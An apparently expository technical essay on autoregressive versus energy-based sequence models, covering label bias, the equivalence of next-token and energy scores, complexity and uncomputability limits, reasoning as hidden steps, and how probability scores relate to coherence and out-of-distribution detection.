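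Any-order autoregressive models address this by learning to predict variables in every possible order. In *Generative Marginalization Models*, Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2024) point out that computing the probability of one configuration with such a model can take as many passes through the network as there are variables. They instead trained a network to output the probability of any partial configuration in one pass, with a special symbol marking the variables to sum out. These probabilities must be consistent. For example, the probability of "night" multiplied by the probability of "lamp off" given "night" should equal the probability of both. Training enforces this only approximately, so the method is faster but somewhat less exact.

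### Why text suits the method

Dai and Du give two reasons why language models can tolerate the drawbacks of building a configuration one part at a time. First, text already has an order, the one in which people write and read it, so nobody has to choose or learn one. The pixels of an image have no equally obvious order. Second, a transformer computes its scores from the entire prefix and is flexible enough to approximate complicated conditional probabilities. Causal masking keeps training efficient even for very large models.

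A natural order isn't necessarily an easy one. A report that gives its conclusion before its evidence is like the lamp room with brightness first, because the opening sentence has to account for reasons the model hasn't written yet.

The saving in normalisation is enormous. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the number of terms to add up when the vocabulary has V tokens and the text is T tokens long:

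- With local normalisation, there are V terms at each of T positions, or V × T in total.
- With global normalisation over all sequences of that length, there are V to the power of T terms.

For three yes/no variables, the autoregressive model sums 6 terms in total and the energy-based model sums 8. For a 20-token sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000, the autoregressive model sums one million terms, while the number of terms for the energy-based model has 94 digits. Miranda likens this to paying the same debt in instalments or in a single payment. The comparison fits the denominators but leaves out the work of learning the scores. Each autoregressive sum is small because the network has already learned to approximate the sums over later tokens. The energy-based model may never have to compute its own sum, Z, because comparing two configurations doesn't require it.

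### Label bias

Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira's *Conditional Random Fields* (2001) named a problem with local normalisation, the label bias problem. It arises in models that read an input sequence, such as sounds or words, and label it step by step. Because the probabilities at each step add up to one, all the probability that reaches a partial labelling must pass to its continuations. New evidence can change how the continuations share that probability, but it cannot reduce the total.

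Their example, adapted from Léon Bottou's 1991 thesis, is a small model meant to distinguish "rib" from "rob", with a separate path for each word. The letter "r" fits both words, so each path gets about half the probability. The next letter should identify the word, but each path now has only one possible continuation, which must receive probability one. Even if the letter is "i", the path for "rob" keeps its full half. The two words therefore end up about equally likely whatever the second letter is, and if "rob" was slightly more common in training, the model always outputs "rob".

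Lafferty and colleagues' solution is the conditional random field, which normalises once over all labellings of the input. Every continuation at a step can then score low, so an "i" on the "rob" path lowers the score of the whole path. In this report's terms, it is an energy-based model of the labels given the input.

*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) proves that training cannot always overcome this limitation. Suppose the input "a b c" should get the labels A B C, and "a b e" should get A D E. A model that has read only as far as "b" has no way to determine whether the second label should be B or D. If it normalises locally, it must split the probability between them, so its probabilities for the two correct label sequences add up to at most one. A globally normalised model with the same restricted view at each step can bring both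 close to one, because the score for the third label can rule out the wrong second label. Giving the local model a fixed amount of lookahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the input can contain more copies of "b" than the model can look past.

Andor and colleagues also found an example in practice when they trained models to shorten news sentences by marking each word "keep" or "drop". For a sentence about Pervez Musharraf appearing in court, the locally normalised model gave probability 0.16 to dropping every word and 0.13 to a sensible answer. The error therefore came from the model's probabilities rather than from the search. The globally normalised model gave the empty answer a probability of less than 0.0001.

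The proof applies to models that label a given input, and the results differ for joint models, which also generate the input. In the "rib" example, the letters are given, so the model never has to estimate their probability. If it had to generate them too, the "rob" path would give "i" a tiny probability, making the product for that path tiny as well. An ordinary language model likewise assigns a probability to each token it generates. In the lamp room, "bright" after "night, lamp off" multiplies the configuration's probability by 0.018.

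The 2024 monograph *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* argues that label bias affects joint models too. Its example is a model that predicts each word only from the one before, trained on three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea". This model gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, although "likes" is the more common form. A globally normalised model using the same word pairs makes "Alice likes tea" about twice as probable.

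I find this example less convincing than the "rib" one because the tie depends on the model giving every unseen word pair the same small probability. If it gave a higher probability to pairs that end in a common word, it would break the tie in favour of "Alice likes tea" without any global normalisation.

### When access to the whole input removes the bias

The limitation in Andor and colleagues' proof does not apply to a locally normalised model if every step can use the entire input. The model can then read the "c" or "e" before choosing between B and D. The chain rule guarantees that suitable conditional probabilities exist for any distribution over labels, but the network still has to be powerful enough to learn them.

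In experiments by Andor and colleagues, global normalisation helped parsers much less when they could look ahead in the input. Parsers work out the grammatical links between words, and these used beam search, which keeps several of the best partial answers at each step. Without lookahead, the locally normalised parser reached 81.35% accuracy and the globally normalised one 93.60%. With lookahead, the scores were 93.07% and 94.01%, so the gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 1.

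Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, found a similar pattern when assigning detailed grammatical tags to words. With beam search, a conventionally trained local model scored about 78% when its input stopped at the current word and 93% when its input was the whole sentence. After further training that accounted for beam search, local and global models with the whole sentence as input scored almost the same, 93.76% and 93.73%.

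The problem still matters when later input isn't available yet, as in live captioning, which has to produce words before the speaker finishes. In *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a globally normalised streaming recogniser. Its scores depend on only a limited number of previous labels, which makes the global sum small enough to calculate exactly. On Librispeech, a collection of recorded speech, global normalisation closed more than half of the gap in word error rate between streaming systems and systems that use the whole recording.

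A chatbot is closer to the second kind of system in how it handles its prompt, because it can use the whole prompt before producing the first token of its answer. The prompt therefore doesn't cause label bias from unseen input. The later tokens of the answer don't exist yet, but they are outputs, and the chain rule allows the earlier probabilities to account for them.

Goyal and colleagues identify another possible source of bias, which can remain even when the model sees the whole input. Beam search keeps only a few partial answers. Under local normalisation, the probabilities of a bad partial answer's continuations still sum to one, so these continuations can displace those of a better answer. With global normalisation, training can lower the scores of all the bad answer's continuations.

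Their German-to-English translation results give only limited support to this as a practical advantage. Starting from a model trained to keep its unnormalised scores close to probabilities, global normalisation scored 29.27 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and local normalisation scored 27.71. Starting from a conventionally trained model, local normalisation scored 29.28 and global normalisation scored 26.24. The two methods' best scores therefore differed by only 0.01.

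## Where the two are equivalent and where they are not

The lamp room has the same probabilities whether one computes them from energies or builds them up one variable at a time. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any energy over sequences of limited length, exactly one set of next-token probabilities gives the same distribution. The proof establishes which distributions each kind of model can represent. It doesn't show that a network of reasonable size can compute those next-token probabilities, and for some energies almost certainly no such network can.

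### Converting an energy into next-token scores

Blondel and colleagues use a score R, which is minus the energy, so a higher score means a better fit. They write R as a sum of immediate scores r, one for each token given the tokens before it. This is always possible, because the last token's immediate score can equal R while all the others are zero.

An autoregressive model needs a different score, q, which it feeds into softmax at each step:

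q(prefix, token) = r(prefix, token) + V(prefix + token)

V(prefix) = log(sum of exp(q(prefix, w)) over every possible next token w)

The operation in the second line is called log-sum-exp. V is zero once the sequence has ended, so the calculation starts from the last token, where q equals r, and works backwards. V(prefix) is the logarithm of a sum over every possible completion of the sequence, where each term is e to the power of the sum of that completion's remaining immediate scores.

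This works because softmax gives each token the probability exp(q − V(prefix)), which equals exp(r + V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)) by the first equation. When these probabilities are multiplied along a sequence, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(start) remains. The product is exp(R − V(start)), which is the Boltzmann distribution, with V(start) equal to the logarithm of the partition function Z.

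In the lamp room, the immediate score is −1 for turning the lamp on by day, −4 for a brightness that breaks the rule, and 0 for everything else.

| Choice | Immediate score r | Value V of what follows | Next-token score q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
| Day | 0 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.406 |
| Lamp off, given night | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
| Lamp on, given night | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.500 |
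| Lamp off, given day | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.731 |
| Lamp on, given day | −1 | 0.018 | −0.982 | 0.269 |
| Brightness that fits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| Brightness that breaks the rule | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |

Applying log-sum-exp to the scores for night and day gives 1.232, which is the logarithm of the room's Z of 3.43.

There is more than one way to split an energy into immediate scores, but every split gives the same next-token probabilities. For example, the penalty for waste could apply at the brightness step instead of the lamp step. Both brightness scores after "day, lamp on" would then fall by 1, which leaves their softmax probabilities unchanged because the shift is the same for both.

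The conversion also runs in reverse, from next-token scores to an energy, with r(prefix, token) = q(prefix, token) − V(prefix + token). Blondel and colleagues put this at about N × T operations for a vocabulary of N tokens and a length of T, since each V needs only the scores for a single step. Going from an energy to next-token scores takes on the order of N^T operations, because the backward calculation has to visit every possible prefix.

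### What the conversion implies about lookahead

The first equation is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best option that follows. The soft version replaces the value of the best option with the log-sum-exp of the values of all the options, which is correct when the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. In a language model, the state is the text so far. Because the text only grows, the model never returns to an earlier state, and a single backward pass solves the equation exactly. Reinforcement learning problems in which states can recur usually need repeated approximation.

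In the lamp room, using the best completion and using log-sum-exp give different results at the first step. Night and day each have a best completion with energy 0, so the ordinary equation gives them the same score. The soft equation gives night a higher score because it has more good completions. A next-token score therefore depends on both how many good continuations there are and how good the best one is, so the most probable first token may not begin the most probable sequence.

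In the equation, correct next-token scores already include a sum over everything that could follow. The model doesn't search through these futures while it writes, because training has already built their combined effect into the scores. This addresses one version of the criticism, often made, that an autoregressive model can't look ahead because it sees only the tokens already written. According to the plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for ICML 2026, a model that predicted the next word perfectly would act as if it had planned its whole response in advance.

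Real models don't predict perfectly, so how well the equivalence holds in practice depends largely on how close training brings them to perfect prediction. Blondel and colleagues proved that next-token training and fitting an energy to whole sequences have the same minimum loss. Fitting the data converts between the two implicitly, so nobody has to carry out the computationally demanding conversion directly. But the proof assumes unrestricted functions, as if the model could store a separate score for every prefix and token.

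Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the training objective is not at fault, and that such failures must come from imperfect optimisation or from networks that cannot represent the right scores. This is a fair defence of the objective, but it is less reassuring about actual language models, which all have limited networks and imperfect training. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the network must use only the past to compute q, which both scores the current token and summarises all possible futures. An energy network can read the whole sequence and only has to score it.

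### How errors in the scores add up

Sometimes the starting point is an energy instead of data, as when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that a reward function scores highly. The autoregressive model then has to imitate the energy-based one, a process called distillation. Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting error:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × T × (largest error in any next-token score)

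The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to a sequence, and it is zero when they are identical. The bound holds because if every score at a step is off by at most ε, each token's log-probability is off by at most 2ε, and these errors add up over at most T steps.

For the lamp room's three steps, a largest error of 0.01 limits the divergence to 0.06. For a 1,000-token answer, the same error limits it to 20, which would allow the two models' probabilities for a typical answer to differ by a factor of almost 500 million. The real divergence may be far smaller, because the bound uses the largest error on any prefix, including prefixes the model almost never produces.

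Blondel and colleagues also cite a theorem that a transformer limited to earlier tokens can approximate the correct scores to any accuracy. The theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights.

Their experiments used so few possible sequences that they could sum over all of them exactly. One setup had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, which gives 4,096 sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and length 8, which gives 65,536. They trained an energy-based transformer that read the whole sequence and an autoregressive one that read only earlier tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The models' raw scores differed but matched after the conversion. The autoregressive model was slightly less sensitive to the learning rate, which controls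 the size of each training step.

In one variant, almost all the probability was on a single sequence. The KL divergence fell to zero even though the scores never matched, because many different sets of scores produce nearly the same probabilities in that case. The bound held but was very loose.

These results confirm the algebra but are weak evidence about long texts. The data were artificial, and the larger networks had 76,609 parameters, more than the number of possible sequences, so they could in principle memorise the value of every prefix. No network can do that for a page of text.

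### Sequences that are easy to check but hard to continue

Blondel and colleagues left for future work a formal comparison of how hard R and q are to learn. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that q can be far harder to compute than R. It describes a set of sequences for which a computer can easily check whether a complete sequence belongs, but which no autoregressive model of manageable size and speed can reproduce.

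"Manageable" here means that the running time and the number of parameters grow at most polynomially with the sequence length n, that is, no faster than some fixed power such as n² or n³. Lin and colleagues don't restrict how the parameters are found. Training can use unlimited data and computation, and each length can even have its own set of parameters.

The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A)" is true only when A is false and B is true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but no known method quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every formula that has one. A formula with 300 variables has more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe.

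Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, here the satisfying assignment, that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Lin and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time method solves all of NP, even with a polynomial amount of stored advice for each input length. The advice represents a network's trained parameters. This assumption, written "NP is not contained in P/poly", is unproven but widely believed.

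Lin and colleagues constructed sequences in which a formula is followed by an assignment that makes it true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, "(A or B) and (not A)" followed by 01 is in the set, but the same formula followed by 11 is not. It is easy to write an energy function for this set that substitutes the values into the formula and gives infinite energy, and hence zero probability, if the result is false.

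An autoregressive model has to choose the first digit after reading only the formula. To show how hard this can be, Lin and colleagues turn any formula into a slightly longer one by adding a new variable X at the front. The new formula is true in two situations: when all the variables including X are false, or when X is true and the original formula is true. For the example above, this gives:

(not X and not A and not B) or (X and (A or B) and not A)

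Exactly two assignments satisfy the modified formula, 000 and 101. They are equally likely, so the next digit after the formula is 1 with probability one half. If the original formula had been "(A or B) and (not A) and (not B)", which can never be true, only 000 would remain, and the probability of a 1 would be zero. In general, if k assignments satisfy the original formula, the probability of a 1 is k/(k + 1).

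We can therefore tell from a single next-token probability whether the original formula can be satisfied. If an autoregressive model of polynomial size and running time could compute all such probabilities, it would solve satisfiability and contradict the assumption. The all-false assignment guarantees that the new formula always has at least one valid continuation, so the probability is defined.

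The lamp room has no such difficulty, because every partial configuration has a valid completion. After "night, lamp off", the model can avoid a contradiction by choosing "dark". In a satisfiability problem, a bad first digit may leave no valid continuation. The probabilities at each later step must still add up to one, so the model then has to complete the sequence incorrectly. It can avoid this only by detecting the dead end before choosing that digit, which takes too much computation. Label bias has a similar cause, since there too the model must divide all the probability that reaches a bad partial answer among its continuations.

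Lin and colleagues prove a further theorem for the case where every sequence is possible, as it is when softmax gives every token at least a tiny probability. Even then, there are energies whose next-token probabilities no such model can approximate to within any constant factor, with or without randomness. For the satisfiability sequences, a model that gives every valid sequence some probability must also rank some impossible sequence at least as high as a possible one.

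*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result that is closer to how people use language models. If a fast test accepts or rejects each finished output of an autoregressive model, the accepted outputs can form a set of sequences that no polynomial-time autoregressive model produces exactly. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no polynomial-time solution.

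An autoregressive network can still check a finished answer. Given a formula and an assignment, it could write "valid" or "invalid" as the next token, and computing that token takes only polynomial time. The theorems concern the probability the model assigns to the sequence itself.

### Four kinds of model

Lin and colleagues compare four families of models by what each makes efficient and by which supports each can have. A model's support is the set of sequences to which it gives a probability above zero. P is the class of sets whose members a computer can recognise in polynomial time, such as the set of formulas paired with correct assignments. The entries for the first two families depend on the assumption about NP.

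| Model family | Compact parameters? | Efficient scoring? | Efficient sampling and normalisation? | Possible supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some sets in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | Every set in P, but no NP-complete set |
| Autoregressive with hidden steps | Yes | No | Yes | Every set in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

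Each of the last three families is less efficient in one way but can represent a wider range of supports. A lookup table stores the answer for every possible sequence, so it can represent anything, but its size grows exponentially with length. The theorem of Lin and colleagues is therefore consistent with the equivalence proved by Blondel and colleagues. For any fixed length, some table of next-token scores matches the energy exactly, but Lin and colleagues show that for certain energies the model must grow faster than any polynomial in the sequence length.

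An energy-based model that scores a complete sequence in polynomial time can't recognise every satisfiable formula from the formula alone. It can check whether a given assignment satisfies the formula, but finding such an assignment is as hard for it as for any other model.

### When nobody can compute Z

An energy has a wider range, but converting it to a probability requires the partition function, Z. If sequences have a maximum length, Z is a finite sum that a computer with unlimited time could finish, though it may have far too many terms to add up in practice.

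If sequences can be arbitrarily long, Z may be impossible to compute even with unlimited time. Lin and McCarthy (2022) proved this in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*. They used the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop.

Lin and McCarthy take any program that needs no input and define a weight, exp(−E), for every string of zeros and ones. A string of length n gets a weight of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ strings of each length n, so the weights of all the strings add up to exactly 1. If the program stops, the string that records its complete run gets an extra weight of 1. It is easy to check whether a string is such a record by verifying each step.

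If the program stops, one such record exists and Z is 2. If it runs forever, no such record exists and Z is 1. An algorithm that computed Z for every energy of this kind would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

Approximation doesn't help in general. The extra weight can be any positive number, so the two possible values of Z can be arbitrarily far apart. Lin and McCarthy show that no randomised algorithm can reliably estimate Z to within any fixed factor for all these models. Adding up the weights of longer and longer strings gives a total that approaches Z, but there is no general way to know how close it is. Lin and McCarthy also construct a single model whose Z is either 1 or 2, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, cannot prove which.

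This result requires very expressive models. Lin and McCarthy prove that a certain class of transformers is expressive enough, but these transformers have unlimited numerical precision, unlike the networks people run. The construction also requires unlimited length. Blondel and colleagues set a maximum length, which makes every Z a finite sum.

One can compare two sequences under the same energy-based model even if its partition function Z is uncomputable, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. But finding out which of two such models gives a set of real sentences higher probability requires both partition functions, and Lin and McCarthy show that no algorithm can decide this in general. Autoregressive models avoid this problem because their probabilities are already normalised.

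### Escaping the limit with hidden steps

Autoregressive models can avoid the limit by writing intermediate tokens that are not part of the final sequence. In the satisfiability example, the model could first write an assignment, say 01, then write a formula that is true under it, which is easy to do one part at a time, and finally copy out the assignment. Deleting the first copy of the assignment leaves a formula followed by a correct solution. The model can produce every such sequence this way without ever reaching a dead end.

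Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models that write hidden notes before the visible text can have any set in NP as their support, which energy-based models cannot. The notes have to come before the text that depends on them, since notes written afterwards add no expressive power. Computing the probability of the visible text becomes hard, because it requires summing over every note that could have led to it, and there may be exponentially many. Sampling stays easy, because the model only has to write one note and continue.

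A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before its answer has this structure, with the reasoning as the note and the answer as the visible text. Lin and colleagues cite an early version called "self-talk", in which a language model generated an analysis of the text so far before predicting what came next. It is less clear how much expressive power current models gain from such reasoning. Blondel and colleagues leave the effect of "thinking traces" to future research, and their equivalence covers only models without hidden steps.

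The satisfiability example suggests one limit on the gain. The trick works because the model chooses the solution before it writes the problem. A user usually supplies the problem first, so the reasoning has to find a solution. Reasoning can help a great deal because it gives the model more computation than it would have for a single token. But if the reasoning has polynomial length, the total computation is still polynomial, so under the same assumption the model cannot solve every satisfiability problem.

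Another option is to put more computation into each step. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) uses possible continuations to help predict the next token. On several tasks, this outperformed larger ordinary transformers. Limited lookahead can make better use of a given network, but it doesn't remove the theoretical barrier, which holds for any polynomial amount of computation per step.

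### What the theorems leave open about ordinary text

Lin and colleagues argue from their theorems that standard autoregressive models lack the right structure to capture important regularities of language, such as the fact that people construct texts to be logically coherent. They point out that deciding whether one statement follows from others is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding the best pronunciation is also NP-hard under Optimality Theory, a linguistic theory in which a word's spoken form is the one that best satisfies a ranked list of constraints.

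This claim goes further than the theorems. NP-hardness describes a problem as a whole, so the cases that come up in practice may be easy even if no fast method solves every case. Speakers pronounce words without noticeable delay, so if Optimality Theory is right, the cases they meet can't require an exhaustive search. Similarly, a story about a dark room has to fit a few simple facts about lamps and daylight, not satisfy a formula with hundreds of entangled variables.

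*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) makes the general point that worst-case results don't account for average-case complexity, and lists this among the reasons arguments against language models fall short of proof. Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether their result extends to most sets in P. The theorems describe growth as sequences get longer, but don't give a length at which a particular language model must fail.

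Ordinary text resembles the constructed examples in that people often work things out before they write, and readers see only the result. A textbook exercise may have a neat answer because its author chose the answer first. A model trained on the finished page has to predict the exercise without seeing that choice. But the theorems don't establish how often this makes a next-token probability too hard for a large network to approximate.

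Lin and colleagues ran pilot tests in which energy-based models trained from scratch predicted unseen text less well than comparable autoregressive models. They suggest several possible reasons, including the training method, which avoided computing Z and used the data less efficiently. Energy-based models have a greater range in theory, but this helps only if training can find the right energy.

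For sequences of limited length, the two kinds of model can represent the same distributions but differ in which quantities are easy to compute. With an energy-based model, comparing finished configurations takes little computation, but drawing a fair sample or finding an exact probability may take a great deal. An autoregressive model makes sampling and finding exact probabilities easy, provided the network can learn the next-token scores. This advantage also depends on queries following the order in which the model generates. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) notes that finding the single most probable sequence under such a model is NP-hard in general, as is computing the probability of some parts given an arbitrary selection of others.

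## What coherence is and how well scores detect its absence

An energy-based model seems well suited to finding contradictions because it can compare two finished configurations with little computation. However, a configuration's energy may be low because its parts fit together or only because the configuration is common, and a contradiction detector has to distinguish these cases.

### Fitting together, being likely and having consistent probabilities

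Coherence is different from probability. A passer-by is quite likely to be right-handed and own a phone, but neither fact makes the other more likely. An unlikely configuration can also be very coherent, as when a street floods and the neighbours have put out sandbags.

Statisticians use "coherent" differently, for a set of probabilities that obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to one. An autoregressive model always has this property, because its factors define a single joint distribution from which every other probability follows. But a model can have this property and still give "night, lamp off, bright" a probability of 0.9.

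The guarantee also doesn't cover a chatbot's answers to separate questions. In *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, Song, Son and Lee (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, groups of related questions, one question at a time. A group might ask whether carbon dioxide increases the number of polar bears and whether it decreases it. Only 51.1% of the sets of answers were consistent. The model didn't break any rule of probability, because each answer follows a different prefix, and the chance of "yes" after one question doesn't constrain the chance of "yes" after another.

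### A measure of fit

In 1999 the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by dividing the probability of the whole by the product of the probabilities of its parts:

C = p(x1, ..., xn) / (p(x1) × ... × p(xn))

The denominator is the probability the whole would have if the parts were independent. A value of 1 means the parts have no overall effect on one another's probability. A value above 1 means they support one another, and a value below 1 means they clash.

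In the lamp room, night and lamp off each have probability 0.594, and bright has probability 0.696. The product of the three is 0.245, but the actual probability of "night, lamp off, bright" is 0.0053. C is the ratio of the actual probability to the product, about 0.022, so the combination is 46 times rarer than it would be if the three facts were unrelated. For "day, lamp off, bright", C is 1.74.

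| Configuration | Energy | C |
|---|---|---|
| Night, lamp off, dark | 0 | 2.72 |
| Night, lamp on, bright | 0 | 1.74 |
| Day, lamp off, bright | 0 | 1.74 |
| Day, lamp on, bright | 1 | 0.93 |
| Night, lamp on, dark | 4 | 0.073 |
| Day, lamp off, dark | 4 | 0.073 |
| Night, lamp off, bright | 4 | 0.022 |
| Day, lamp on, dark | 5 | 0.039 |

Energy and coherence mostly agree in this table. The top three rows have the same energy, but the dark room has a higher coherence score because darkness is the rarer condition, so its presence where expected raises the score more. Energy and coherence rank the last two rows in opposite orders. "Day, lamp on, dark" has the highest energy, but "night, lamp off, bright" is less coherent by Shogenji's measure.

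Taking logarithms shows what the energy lacks:

log C = −E − log Z − (sum of log p(xi) over the parts)

Z doesn't affect the ranking, but the last sum does, and a raw energy doesn't supply it. Each p(xi) is itself a sum over all configurations that contain that part, and there are usually too many to add up. An autoregressive model gives p(xi) directly only for the part it generates first.

The flooded street shows that a coherent state can have high energy. Suppose the street floods on one day in 1,000, sandbags are out on one day in 1,000, and both happen together on 0.8 days in 1,000. Then C is 800 for a flood with sandbags and almost exactly 1 for an ordinary dry day without them. If energy is minus the logarithm of the probability, the ordinary day has energy 0.001, the flood with sandbags 7.1, and a flood without sandbags 8.5. An energy threshold that lets through only ordinary days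 therefore flags both kinds of flood, even though the one with sandbags is coherent.

Shogenji's measure also has faults. It gives "day, lamp on, bright" a value slightly below 1, although the room obeys the brightness rule, because people rarely turn lamps on during the day. Agreement in one part of a description can also hide a clash in another. If the street and the lamp room are unrelated, their values multiply. A description containing both the flood with sandbags and the impossible room then gets 800 × 0.022, or about 17, which counts as highly coherent even though part of the description cannot be true.

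### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

Another approach is to count broken constraints instead of using frequencies. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998), Thagard and Verbeurgt start with a set of elements, such as hypotheses and observations, that one can accept or reject. A positive constraint links two elements that belong together, and accepting both or rejecting both satisfies it. A negative constraint links two that conflict, and accepting exactly one satisfies it. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

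This is the same problem as finding the lowest energy of a Hopfield network. If accepted elements are +1 and rejected ones are −1, the product of two linked elements is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The satisfied weight is then a constant plus half the sum of weight × product, with a minus sign for negative constraints. Maximising it means minimising an energy with those weights. Paul Smolensky's harmony theory (1986) made a similar connection, starting from neural networks. Its "harmony" is minus an energy, and states of higher harmony are more probable.

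Constraints between pairs have the weakness of a Boltzmann machine without hidden units: they cannot express the staircase rule. Constraints on larger groups can. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* uses an energy equal to the number of clauses of a logical formula that a configuration violates. The lamp rule takes three clauses:

- The room is dark, or it is day, or the lamp is on.
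- The room is bright, or it is night.
- The room is bright, or the lamp is off.

"Night, lamp off, bright" violates only the first clause, which mentions all three variables, so checking the variables in pairs misses it. "Day, lamp on, dark" violates the other two clauses. All four possible rooms violate no clauses and get an energy of 0, including the wasteful one with the lamp on during the day.

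Coherence can be written as an energy here because each constraint adds a penalty independently of the others. Dai and Du describe the general version, a Markov random field, whose energy has one term for each group of variables that interact directly.

An energy defined by hand-written constraints measures coherence. Fitting an energy to data by maximum likelihood produces a measure of improbability instead, because the best-fitting energy is minus the log-probability, up to a constant. Much of the evidence on detection concerns learned scores, which mix coherence with how common each part is.

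### Step-by-step probabilities also score the whole

Multiplying the lamp room's step-by-step probabilities gives the same probability as its energies do, so an autoregressive model's log-probability is also a single score for the whole configuration. It ranks all eight rooms exactly as the energy does.

The same holds for video once a model has turned it into symbols. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the changes in a 33-frame clip into a sequence of 256 symbols, from a vocabulary of about 25,000. A language model then predicts the sequence from the first frame and a short description of the action. Adding up the 256 log-probabilities gives one score for how the whole scene develops.

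So whole-configuration scores cannot inherently catch contradictions that step-by-step probabilities miss. Networks trained to produce whole-configuration scores may still catch contradictions that step-by-step networks miss if they learn the relevant rules more easily, but experiments would need to test this.

Both kinds of score can miss a contradiction in a long configuration. Suppose the negative log-probability of each token in a 1,000-token text has a standard deviation of about 2, independently of the others. The total then has a standard deviation of about 63, while a contradiction like the one in the lamp room adds only about 4, so no threshold on the total will reliably find it. Comparing the text with a copy that differs in one word removes most of this variation, and an autoregressive model can also show which token was surprising. Results therefore depend heavily on whether a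 test compares matched pairs or judges single items.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The oldest of these experiments concern out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that several kinds of generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs. One of these models was autoregressive and generated images pixel by pixel. The house-number pictures are smoother and vary less, and a model of natural images gives smooth images high probability whatever they depict.

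Later methods corrected for this. Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) divided the likelihood by that of a second model meant to capture only background statistics, and Joan Serrà and colleagues (2020) adjusted it for how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the image. Both corrections resemble Shogenji's division because they remove the part of the score unrelated to how the content fits together.

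*Energy-based out-of-distribution detection* (2020) instead computes an energy from the scores that an ordinary image classifier gives each category. The energy is minus the log-sum-exp of those scores, so it is low when at least one score is high. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Suppose one image gets scores of 10, 2 and 2 for three categories and another gets 1, −7 and −7. Softmax gives both images the same probabilities, with more than 99.9% on the first category, but their energies are −10 and −1. The second image's higher energy suggests that it is much less like the images the classifier was trained on.

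The method works on a classifier that is already trained, but the energy can also serve as an additional training objective. Without that extra training, the usual classification loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. Any link between that level and an input's familiarity is a pattern observed in trained networks and could fail.

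More recent energy models estimate image probabilities much better. *Learning normalized image densities* (2025) trained a network on small ImageNet images, with energies normalised so they can be read directly as log-probabilities. Its likelihoods were close to the best reported, and two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly identical values. This agreement suggests that the scores reflect the images rather than chance differences in training.

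Detecting unfamiliar inputs, even perfectly, is different from detecting incoherence. A photograph of a zebra is unfamiliar to a vehicle classifier, but its parts are consistent with each other. The description "night, lamp off, bright" is incoherent even though each part is familiar.

### Surprise at impossible videos

Videos of impossible events test coherence more directly. Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and measure which event the infants look at longer. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test to V-JEPA, a model that predicts learned representations of missing parts of a video. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a clip and measured the distance between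 its predicted representation of the next part and the representation of the real one. They counted the model as correct on a pair if this error was larger for the impossible video.

On three benchmarks where guessing gives 50%, V-JEPA scored 98% (IntPhys), 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel-lab). Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they asked in words to pick the impossible video. Only V-JEPA did significantly better than a set of 20 untrained networks on all three benchmarks. For each method, they reported results at the context length that worked best.

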